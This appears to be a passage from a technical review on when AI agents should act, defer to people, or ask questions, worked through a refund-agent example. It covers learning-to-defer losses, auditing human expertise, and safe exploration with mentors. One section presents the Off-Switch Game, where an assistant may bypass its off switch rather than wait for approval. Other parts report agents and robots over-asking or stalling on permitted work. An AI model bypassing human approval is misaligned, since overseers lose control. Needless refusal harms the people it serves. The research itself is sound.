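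These models date from late 2025, and their successors may judge their own work better. The overconfidence was the smaller problem, because a developer can correct it by rescaling the estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, rescaling cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling could not make the reviewers better at telling successful repairs from failed ones. Given one of each, they rated the successful repair higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An agent like this has an almost flat risk-coverage curve, so declining its least confident cases would remove few of its failures.

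Telling the reviewers to look for bugs improved the ranking for two of the three models, to 57% and 64%, though 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' confidence exceeds their success, but its assessment of ranking is more favorable. It recommends using the confidence scores to order cases and rescaling them before treating them as probabilities.

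Uncertainty scores can also be misleading when inputs are ambiguous. Goloburda and colleagues found that questions too vague to answer got lower uncertainty scores than clear questions the model answered wrongly, so the model appeared more confident when it should have asked for clarification. They also cite a 2026 result by Tomov and colleagues that uncertainty-scoring methods can perform almost at random when the uncertainty is irreducible.

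Many methods look for ambiguity by checking whether a model's answers vary. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) explains why this can fail. If a model is asked "Who won the championship in 2024?" and knows the winner in only one sport, it may give the same name every time, so the check misses the ambiguity. The paper proposes listing the plausible readings of the question instead. That would help with vague wording but not with the common refund request, which has only one plausible reading.

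The evidence therefore favors estimating *p* from outcomes over asking the model for it. The company can get a usable figure by checking a random sample of requests against the ledger, however confident the agent is. It has to repeat the check when the mix of customers changes.

### When declining is worse than guessing

Critics can object that when an agent declines, somebody still has to act, and the delay may do more damage than a mistake. Chow's rule accounts for this through the penalty it assigns to declining, but only if that penalty reflects the actual consequences of declining at the time.

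Asking for help can cause delays when many agents ask at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that stalled cars blocked traffic and that the power failure had also knocked out cellular networks.

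Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it operated fewer cars, and the company says they worked in smaller outages. In a large outage, every car faced the same uncertainty at once, so asking became more disruptive just when the cars did it most. Waiting in the road is also a decision, because it affects everyone behind the car. Treating the junction as a four-way stop was imperfect, but for many of the cars it was probably better than waiting. Waymo drew a similar conclusion and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed "more decisively".

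The refund agent could make the same mistake on a busy day. Suppose the queue grows until each declined request costs 25, but the agent still assumes a fee of 8. It keeps declining the common request at a cost of 25, when paying would cost 20 on average, even though paying is wrong for one customer in five. With the correct fee, the agent would pay when the probability that paying is wrong is below 0.25, refuse when it is above 0.375, and decline only in between. An agent that declines therefore needs a current estimate of the waiting time, as well as a default action for when nobody answers.

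Even an up-to-date fee doesn't account for differences between staff. A clerk who often misreads the ledger costs the company more than one who rarely does, and the difference may be large enough to change which requests the agent should hand over.

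## Deferral to someone who knows more

If the company knows which clerk will take over a case, it can count that clerk's mistakes as part of the price of handing it over. Suppose the fee of 8 covers only the clerk's time and the customer's wait, and the clerk misreads the ledger 5% of the time with either kind of customer. A misreading costs 40 if the customer is genuine and 100 if a shop has already paid. Handing over a common request then costs

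8 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100) = 10.6

This is still only slightly more than half the loss of 20 from the agent's own best choice. The calculation treats the 5% as fixed, although people's accuracy can change with the number and kind of cases they receive.

### The cost of the agent and the clerk together

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this approach "learning to defer". They train a model to lower the cost of the whole system, meaning the model together with the person behind it. Let *z* be 1 if the model hands a case over and 0 if it decides the case itself. The cost of one case is

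(1 − *z*) × cost of the model's decision + *z* × (cost of the person's decision + fee)

If the loss from the person's decisions is the same in every case, the second bracket is a constant and the formula becomes the one behind Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues prove this equivalence, but argue that the loss is rarely constant in practice because people are better at some cases than at others. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but recognizes the unpigmented kind poorly, and passes all such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at that kind, the model should decide those cases itself, however uncertain its predictions are.

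The best rule is for the agent to defer on an observation if the clerk's expected loss plus the fee is lower than the expected loss of the agent's own best action. Both expectations are averages over the situations that could have produced the observation, so the agent can apply the rule without seeing the ledger. It only needs to know how often the clerk is right about requests that look like the current one.

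Let *p* again be the probability that a shop has already paid. Deferring to the clerk who errs 5% of the time costs 8 + 0.05 × (100*p* + 40(1 − *p*)), or 10 + 3*p*. Paying is cheaper than deferring if *p* is below about 0.10, and refusing is cheaper if *p* is above about 0.70. With a flat fee of 8, the thresholds were 0.08 and 0.80, so the clerk's mistakes narrow the range in which the agent should defer.

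At the flat fee, the agent had no reason to ask about visiting a shop. Now a "no" brings *p* to 0.1, just under the new threshold of 0.103, so the agent should pay customers who answer "no" and hand over only those who answer "yes". If asking is free, the average cost falls slightly, from 10.6 to 10.36.

The rule can also leave the agent to decide the cases it is least sure about. Suppose some franchise shops keep handwritten ledgers that clerks misread 40% of the time, and two sevenths of the customers asking about purchases there already have their money. At that share, paying and refusing both cost about 28.6, which is the most the agent's best choice can cost. Asking the clerk would cost 8 + 0.4 × 57.1, about 30.9. The agent should therefore decide the franchise requests itself and hand the common ones to the clerk, even though it is surer about those.

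For the common request, deferring saves money as long as the clerk misreads fewer than about 23% of the entries. But even a careful clerk can't help if they see only the agent's screen. They have the same text and the same odds, so the best choice is still to pay everyone. Asking then costs the company 28, made up of the 20 for double payments and the fee of 8, compared with 20 for not asking.

### Learning the rule from past cases

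A company rarely knows its clerks' error rates for every kind of request. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) learn a rule for when to defer from records of the input, the right answer, and the expert's answer. The expert may have used information that isn't in the record.

Training a network to minimize the system cost on these records directly is difficult, because the cost depends only on the decisions, and a slight change to the network's weights usually changes no decision. The cost stays flat and then jumps, so gradual training has no slope to follow. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem is hard even when the predictor and the deferral rule are both straight-line boundaries and some such pair makes no errors. No polynomial-time method can reliably find a pair that does even slightly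 better than guessing, unless NP = RP, which most theorists doubt.

Developers therefore minimize a surrogate, a smoother loss whose lowest point should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. For the refund agent, the network would produce three probabilities, *q*(pay), *q*(refuse) and *q*(defer), and take the action with the highest. For a record with right answer *y* and clerk's answer *m*, the loss is

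−log *q*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log *q*(defer)

where [*m* = *y*] is 1 if the clerk was right and 0 otherwise. If the clerk was wrong, only the first term remains, and training raises the probability of the right answer at the expense of the other two. If the clerk was right, training raises both the right answer and "defer".

Over many records with the same input, the best probability for each answer is proportional to how often that answer is right, and the best probability for "defer" is proportional to how often the clerk is right. For the common request, "pay" is right 80% of the time, "refuse" 20% and the clerk 95%. Dividing each by their sum gives 41% for "pay", 10% for "refuse" and 49% for "defer", so the agent defers. If the clerk were right only 75% of the time, the agent would choose "pay".

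That version treats all errors as equally bad and assigns no cost to deferring. Mozannar and Sontag also give a general version, which multiplies each action's −log *q* by the difference between the highest cost of any action in that record and the action's own cost. The refund agent's records fall into four groups.

| Record | Share | Weight on "pay" | Weight on "refuse" | Weight on "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
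| Genuine, clerk right | 76% | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| Genuine, clerk wrong | 4% | 48 | 8 | 0 |
| Already refunded, clerk right | 19% | 0 | 100 | 92 |
| Already refunded, clerk wrong | 1% | 8 | 108 | 0 |
| Average | | 32.4 | 20.4 | 41.8 |

The network learns to give each action a probability in proportion to its average. Each average is 52.4 minus the action's expected loss, which is 20, 32 or 10.6, so the action with the lowest expected loss is always the most probable. Here that action is "defer", with an expected loss of 10.6 and a probability of 44%.

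A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss, given unlimited data and a free choice among all possible functions. Mozannar and Sontag prove that both versions have this property. A real network can represent only some functions, so the guarantee can fail. Mozannar and colleagues constructed data that a linear predictor and a linear deferral rule could together handle without error, but every earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair.

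The formula suggests a reason. When the clerk was right, the older loss is lowest if the right answer and "defer" get a probability of one half each, although putting everything on either one would have been fine. The replacement that Mozannar and colleagues propose is, up to a constant factor,

−log ( *q*(*y*) + [*m* = *y*] × *q*(defer) )

which is zero for any split between the two. It finds an error-free pair if the family of models contains one, under a mild condition that linear models and many neural networks meet. They also wrote the original problem as an integer program, which software can solve exactly for moderately large datasets. It lets the company cap the share of cases that go to the clerk.

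They could not settle whether the new loss was also Bayes-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is, and found related losses that keep both guarantees when deferring has a general cost, such as a fee on top of the expert's errors. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended such guarantees to choosing among several experts.

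These theorems describe what happens at the minimum of the loss, which training on limited data may never reach. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) cites recent findings that consistent losses with extra "defer" classes can still underfit, so the network fits even its training data poorly.

The records also take a lot of work to collect, because standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that consults at most one expert per case, and only when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. The refund company would still need the true ledger entry for each case, because a clerk's reading alone doesn't show whether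 the clerk was right.

### Training the rule with the predictor or after it

A developer can train the predictor and the deferral rule together, or add the rule to a finished predictor. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the choice matters. The data contains a majority group that the expert classifies perfectly, partly from extra information, and a minority group that a straight boundary can classify. A predictor limited to straight boundaries and trained alone on both groups is likely to fit neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the rule can send the majority to the expert, and the predictor can fit the minority.

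Joint training helps here because the predictor is too simple to predict well on every input. With a flexible enough predictor and plenty of data, a developer can find the same best rule for when to defer by separately estimating how often the predictor and the expert are right, then comparing the two.

The crudest rule to add afterwards sends a case to the expert whenever the predictor's score falls between two thresholds. Madras and colleagues prefer a rule that also uses the input, because the expert's accuracy may vary among cases with similar scores. For example, the franchise requests have a *p* of 0.29, so a rule that defers all scores between 0.10 and 0.70 would send them to a clerk, even though a clerk would do badly on them. Only the name of the shop reveals this.

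Mao and colleagues treat an already trained predictor as one more expert and train only the rule that chooses which expert handles each case. A company that rents its language model and cannot retrain it has to work this way. For the common refund request, the company loses nothing by not retraining, because the predictor has only the 20% share to learn and no group of cases to specialize in.

### Whether the person can tell the cases apart

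Deferral brings the cost of the common request below 20 only if the clerk's answers vary with the ledger among requests that look identical to the agent. A clerk's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they do. The clerk who sees only the agent's screen is right 80% of the time, the same as the agent.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) defines this condition precisely. A set of inputs is indistinguishable to a family of models if no model's output has a covariance with the true outcome of more than a small number α within that set. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The common refund requests meet this definition with α equal to zero, for any family of models, because they all read the same.

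Within such a set, a straight-line fit to the expert's predictions has a lower average squared error than any model in the family. The difference is at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcome, less 2α. In the refund example, a customer who already has the money counts as 1 and a genuine one as 0. Without the ledger, the best prediction is 0.2 for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.16. The readings of the clerk who errs 5% of the time have a covariance of 0.144 with the truth, so the guaranteed improvement is at least 0.083, and the actual improvement is about 0.117. For the clerk without the ledger, the covariance and the guaranteed improvement are both zero.

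Before building anything, a company can test whether an expert's decisions draw on information missing from the inputs. The method in Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), *Auditing for Human Expertise*, pairs past cases that have identical inputs, then swaps the expert's two decisions in randomly chosen pairs. If the expert used nothing beyond the inputs, the swapped decisions should match the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions do better than almost all of the swapped sets, the expert must have used something else.

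They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and hemoglobin. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return in that time.

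| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

A simple cutoff is more accurate than the doctors. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts in the score, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The doctors had information that was unavailable to any model trained on those nine facts, perhaps whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

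The test shows that such knowledge exists, but not that it is worth the doctors' time. In more than 95% of the pairs, a swap did not change the number of errors. The hospital might also gain as much by recording which patients take blood thinners and adding that to the score, just as the refund company could connect its agent to the ledger.

In a 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues looked for cases where human judgment helps. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung in 148 of the patients (29.6%), and in this group the radiologists' judgments tracked the truth better than any algorithm's. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in the group without a collapsed lung, while the algorithms cleared none.

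The same radiologist missed 16% of the real cases in the group, while the algorithms missed none. If a missed collapse is much worse than a false alarm, sending these patients to the radiologist could do more harm than good. The radiologists also saw only the X-ray, so they had no hidden fact like the ledger. Those 148 images were indistinguishable to eight particular algorithms, and a better one might separate them, but no algorithm could do this for the common refund request.

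### Sending information along and correcting the answer

Methods for learning to defer usually assume that the information the expert sees is fixed. Montreuil and colleagues let the system also choose what to send with the case, such as retrieved documents or extra account data, each with its own cost. The best rule finds the option with the lowest total cost for each expert, which may be to send nothing, and then compares the experts on those costs. Suppose privacy rules bar the agent from reading the ledger, but for a fee of 2 it can have the relevant page sent to the clerk, who otherwise sees only the agent's screen. If the clerk misreads 5% of entries, the cost of deferring falls from 28 to 12.6, and asking becomes worthwhile.

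Multiplying one loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of information is a natural way to train such a system, but it can lead to the wrong choice of expert. Suppose one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. But one version of the product loss ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two penalties, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It picks the second expert because it counts the first expert's penalty with extra information, even though nobody would choose that option.

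Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating the expected cost of every combination. In tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, their method had the lowest average cost at every fee, though often by a small margin, such as 0.576 against 0.584. All the experts were models, so the tests don't show how much a person would gain from the added information.

A second extension deals with experts whose errors are consistent. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) describe a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high by the same amount. Its raw forecast may not be worth the fee, but it may be the best one available once that error is subtracted. Their system chooses a correction before it buys an answer and applies the correction when the answer arrives.

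The system has to learn the correction while it is still deciding whom to ask. Its early corrections are poor, so it may overestimate a useful expert's cost, stop asking, and never collect the data that would improve the correction. The method therefore allows for the learning error when it estimates an expert's cost, and gives a bonus to experts it is still unsure about. Under assumptions that include costs linear in the known facts, the average extra cost per decision, compared with an ideal chooser, shrinks toward zero over time. On four data streams, three of them weather records, the total cost was about 2% to 7% below that of the best method that used experts' answers without correcting them.

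Correction would help with a refund clerk who always forgets to deduct return postage, but not with random misreadings, because the agent cannot tell which ones to reverse. The method also requires the agent to learn the true outcome of every decision, including those it made without asking. A weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, but the refund company would have to audit every payment and refusal.

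### When both sides know something the other does not

So far we have assumed that the clerk with the ledger sees everything relevant that the agent sees. In practice, the agent may have a long conversation and a photograph that the clerk never sees. If the agent then defers, the decision uses the clerk's information but not the agent's.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem in a model of whether an AI system lets people switch it off. The assistant can act at once and bypass the off switch, wait for a person to approve or stop the action, or shut itself down. In the model, the assistant and the person want the same outcome, asking carries no penalty, and the person is perfectly rational.

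In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| User's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

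If the assistant always waits, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant waits only with modern code and runs legacy code without asking, which is safe enough because the worst result is −1. A user who knows this rule can also infer from a request for approval that the code is modern.

If the assistant's information adds nothing to what the person already knows about the situation, always deferring is among the best policies. The clerk who has both the ledger and the full request is an example. Never deferring is among the best policies if the person's information adds nothing to the assistant's, as with the clerk who has only the agent's screen. The refund example differs in that asking also has a fee.

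Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user sees only the first digit, the assistant should always ask. If the user sees the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. The extra digit lets them act in every combination except the worst, but only if the assistant stops asking about that type of code.

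More information never lowers the best joint result if the person takes into account why the assistant asked, but it can make the result worse if the person ignores that reason. The refund company's clerks should therefore know the agent's deferral rule. If the agent hands over only customers who said they had been to a shop, the clerk should start from a 60% chance of an earlier refund instead of the usual 20%, and so look harder for a missing entry.

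The result also means that performance can conflict with human control. A company that requires approval for every file deletion would lose 0.75 per task relative to the best policy. It could avoid that loss by having the assistant report the type of code with each request, so that the user could decide every case alone, for an average of 2. This works because the report conveys everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues prove that when messages can convey only part of what the assistant knows, allowing one more message can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does.

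## Asking in the middle of a task

An agent that asks a question instead of deferring gets one fact back and still makes the decision itself, using everything else it knows. In a POMDP, asking a question is an action like any other, so the agent can weigh the downside of asking against the value of the answer.

### What an answer is worth

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. The *value of information* is the expected cost of the best action chosen now, minus the expected cost of the best action chosen after hearing the answer:

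value = minₐ Σₛ *b*(*s*) *C*(*s*, *a*) − Σₒ Pr(*o*) minₐ Σₛ *b*(*s* | *o*) *C*(*s*, *a*)

Here Pr(*o*) is the probability of answer *o*, and *b*(*s* | *o*) is the belief after that answer. The agent should ask if the value exceeds the penalty for asking.

For the common refund request, guessing would cost 20, so an answer from a clerk who never errs is worth 20, and the fee for asking is 8. If the clerk misreads a share *e* of the entries and the agent follows the reading, the mistakes cost 52*e* on average, which reduces the answer's value to 20 − 52*e*. Asking is worth the fee as long as *e* is below about 23%, the same limit as for deferral.

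Asking and deferring differ in value when the clerk is less reliable. Once *e* passes about 38%, it is cheaper to pay even the customers whom the clerk reports as already refunded. The agent would then pay whatever the clerk said, so asking is worth nothing. Deferring can be worse than that, because the agent must accept the clerk's decision, whereas an agent that only asks can ignore the answer.

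The value of a question also depends on what else the agent can ask. A customer's answer about visiting a shop is worth 8.8 to an agent with no clerk to ask, 1.6 if asking a reliable clerk costs 12, and nothing if it costs 8. A question that is worthless alone can still be useful as a first step. Knowing which shop the customer visited doesn't help the agent decide about the refund, but it may help the agent work out which clerk to ask.

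### People as a source of observations

Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007), in *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, built a model around such questions. The agent receives no observations from the world and can learn its state only by consulting an oracle, which may be a person or a very accurate sensor. The oracle reveals the exact state, and each consultation carries a fixed penalty. At each step the agent either acts or consults. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso found that separating the two kinds of action made planning easier, and they solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of combinations of action and state.

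The reliable clerk is an oracle in this sense, but real helpers make mistakes and are sometimes away. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) therefore gives each person in the model a probability of being available and a probability of being right. The robot learns both probabilities while it carries out its task.

Whether asking is worthwhile can depend on how often someone is there to answer. Suppose the refund clerk is at the desk half the time, independently at each attempt, and each attempt costs 8 whether or not anyone answers. On average, trying until someone answers takes two attempts and costs 16, which is less than the 20 for paying right away. If the clerk were there less than 40% of the time, the agent should pay without asking. But absences tend to last, so after one unanswered request, the next is more likely to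 go unanswered.

Helpers often recommend an action instead of stating a fact. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* treats the recommendation as an observation and assumes the helper is trying to cooperate. If the clerk writes only "refuse", the agent can infer that the ledger probably shows a refund and still weigh that against the rest of the conversation.

### Act, ask or refuse

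*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same reasoning to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. The operator sets a penalty for each response in each case, and the system picks the response with the lowest expected penalty.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
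|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot assigns a 70% probability to "clear" and 30% to "ambiguous". The expected loss is 1.5 for executing, 3.7 for refusing and 0.7 for asking, so the robot asks. If "ambiguous" is the only alternative to "clear", the robot asks once the probability of "ambiguous" reaches one in six. If "unsafe" is the only alternative, the threshold is one in 19.

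Derner also proves when asking is optimal if the robot has to make a second decision after the reply. Let *q* be the cost of a question, *p*(*c*) the probability of condition *c*, and κ(*c*) the expected cost of the second decision in that condition. The robot should ask if

*q* + Σ *p*(*c*) κ(*c*) < the lower of the expected costs of executing and refusing now

This is the value-of-information rule with later mistakes included. The term κ is why asking about an unsafe instruction has an expected loss of 2 rather than 1. The person may insist, and a robot that gives in one time in 20 adds an expected loss of 1/20 × 20 = 1.

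Derner fitted the system on 432 household instructions and tested it unchanged on others, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, against 0.57 for a model told the costs and 0.83 for one asked to choose a response directly. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. But it asked a question on 29% of the household items, compared with 23% for the direct prompt, and executed only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92%. In new settings, its lead over the model told the costs was mostly not statistically significant. Each decision also took eleven model outputs instead of one. The tests used written scenes and scripted replies rather than a physical robot.

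The probabilities were harder to get right than the costs. Derner's system gets them partly by asking the model to classify the instruction ten times, and for most instructions all ten answers agreed. A version that relied on these votes alone never executed a clear instruction with two of the six model setups, because it could not distinguish a safe unanimous vote from a risky one. Adding the model's graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this. These scores would not help with the common refund request, because they would be the same for every customer.

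### Searching, working or asking

An agent in the middle of a task often has options besides asking for help. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits.

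A failed search is evidence that the records don't contain the fact. Let *r* be the initial probability that they do, and α the probability that one search finds the fact if it is there. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

*r*α(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − α)ᵏ)

With *r* and α both at 0.5, the chances fall quickly.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the fact is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it |
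|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% |

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left can follow the best policy just by counting its failed searches. It searches until the count reaches a threshold and then asks the manager. A second threshold determines how long it keeps searching while the question waits. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each period of delay and 1 point for the manager's time to answer, and the manager is available in half of all periods. The average wait is then two periods, so a successful search saves 3 points. If each search uses 0.4 points and the chance of success falls from 25% to 17% to 10% over successive searches, only the first two are worthwhile, so the agent should search twice and then just wait.

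The more it costs to interrupt the manager, the longer the agent should search before asking. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent asks at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after six if it costs 60. The refund agent should not search at all, because the order record never contains the ledger entry and *r* is therefore zero.

Having other work to do can make an agent ask for help sooner. An idle agent loses time while it waits for an answer, so it may prefer to search first. A busy agent can work during the wait, but searching would take time away from that work. In one example, there is a 50% chance that the records hold the fact, and a single search settles whether they do. The idle agent searches first and needs the manager half the time. If it has one period of other work to do, it asks immediately, and the manager answers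 75% of the time.

Allowing agents to withdraw questions has a similar effect. In the same example, the manager answers 75% of cases instead of 50%, but the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55 because tasks finish sooner. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask would count both changes as failures.

### Several agents and one person

When agents share a manager, each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that its missing fact is in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the chance is 10%. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task, C, arrives that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the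 meantime, which frees the manager for C.

Exact solutions take too long to compute when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and add up these delays. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the resulting policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once and then asking. A policy that weighs each agent's costs correctly but ignores the queue asked too often and searched too little. Compared with that policy, theirs saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

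In another test, language-model agents chose suppliers for a scripted manager. When the manager was always available, accounting for the queue made almost no difference. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, accounting for the queue saved 11% on average, but the test used only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely.

In the model, every answer is correct and an agent never acts on a guess. Real agents can guess, and the refund agent should guess once it expects waiting for the clerk to cost more than 20.

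### Before a step that cannot be undone

An answer can lose most or all of its value as soon as the agent acts. Before the refund agent pays, the clerk's answer is worth 20. Suppose the company recovers a quarter of its double payments once it notices them. An answer that arrives just after the payment is then worth 0.2 × 100 × 0.25 = 5, which is less than the clerk's fee. If the company could recover none of them, the answer would be worth nothing.

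Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, observe that agents' mistakes often happen "early, confidently, and irreversibly", before any check on the finished work could catch them. They argue that the useful thing to estimate during a task is how much stepping in now would change the outcome. This can differ greatly from how likely the task is to fail, since a task that is already lost is likely to fail but gains nothing from help. In their tests on four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

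Asking as early as possible can also be a mistake, because later steps may settle the matter without help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes this choice for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one while it is still writing. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for handing over is a fifth of the penalty for a wrong answer. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its own chance of being right is below 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Earlier on, the work still to be done also counts against continuing, which raises the threshold. But each further step gives evidence about whether the work is going well, which is a reason to wait.

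Shaikh tested a simple version with a fixed threshold on two coding models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Handing the task to the stronger model midway gave better results at the same cost than judging the finished answer. But the stronger model had no extra information, so the refund agent could not learn what is in the ledger from this kind of help. Shaikh also counts errors only in the final answer, so waiting never counts as harmful. An agent that acts as it goes has to decide whether to ask before it takes the first step it cannot reverse.

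If the helper answers at once, the agent should therefore usually ask just before that step, when it has collected all the evidence it can get on its own. If the helper is slow, the agent should ask earlier and do reversible work while it waits. The refund agent could send its question to the clerk, then request the photograph of the faulty item and draft its reply, as long as it holds the payment until the clerk answers.

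### Learning when mistakes are permanent

So far the agent has known the possible consequences of its actions and how likely they are. An agent that has to learn these by trial and error faces a harder problem if one trial can do permanent damage. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions and two possible worlds. In the first world, one action earns a reward of 1 and lets the agent continue, while the other leads to a trap, a state where it earns nothing forever. In the second world, the actions are swapped. If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, it can't find out without risking the trap, so no learning method does well in both.

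Kosoy's solution is an advisor who can act on the agent's behalf. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of choosing the best action, but the agent can end up performing better than the advisor. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates. Kosoy measures success by *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable. Planning 16 times further ahead halves the upper bound on the agent's average regret and only doubles the upper bound on the number of delegations.

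Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop Kosoy's restriction to a finite number of states. Their agent considers the most probable models of the world until these account for, say, 95% of its belief, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It hands a step to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers never thought to forbid it. These proofs apply to an ideal agent, because the calculations are far too large to carry out.

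*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action for that input. This approach avoids weighing every possible world. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, but the agent never sees these probabilities. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all steps, and its regret is how far this chance falls below the mentor's.

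Their first theorem shows that if the agent's questions become an ever smaller share of its steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the task gets longer. This means the agent almost certainly fails to stay safe in a task where the mentor would certainly have done so.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, and knowing the right answer for one section doesn't help with the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. In the proof's construction, each wrong guess has on average only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but over 450,000 wrong guesses the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

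The second theorem shows that the regret and the rate of asking can both go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a family of rules simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. The algorithm follows a standard learning method, but asks occasionally at random and whenever the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor has approved the proposed action.

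This works because of an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* is safe for input *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action. For any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x′*

This means that the action the mentor took for a similar input is almost as safe for the current input as the action the mentor would take now. *L* limits how quickly that safety can decrease as the inputs become less similar.

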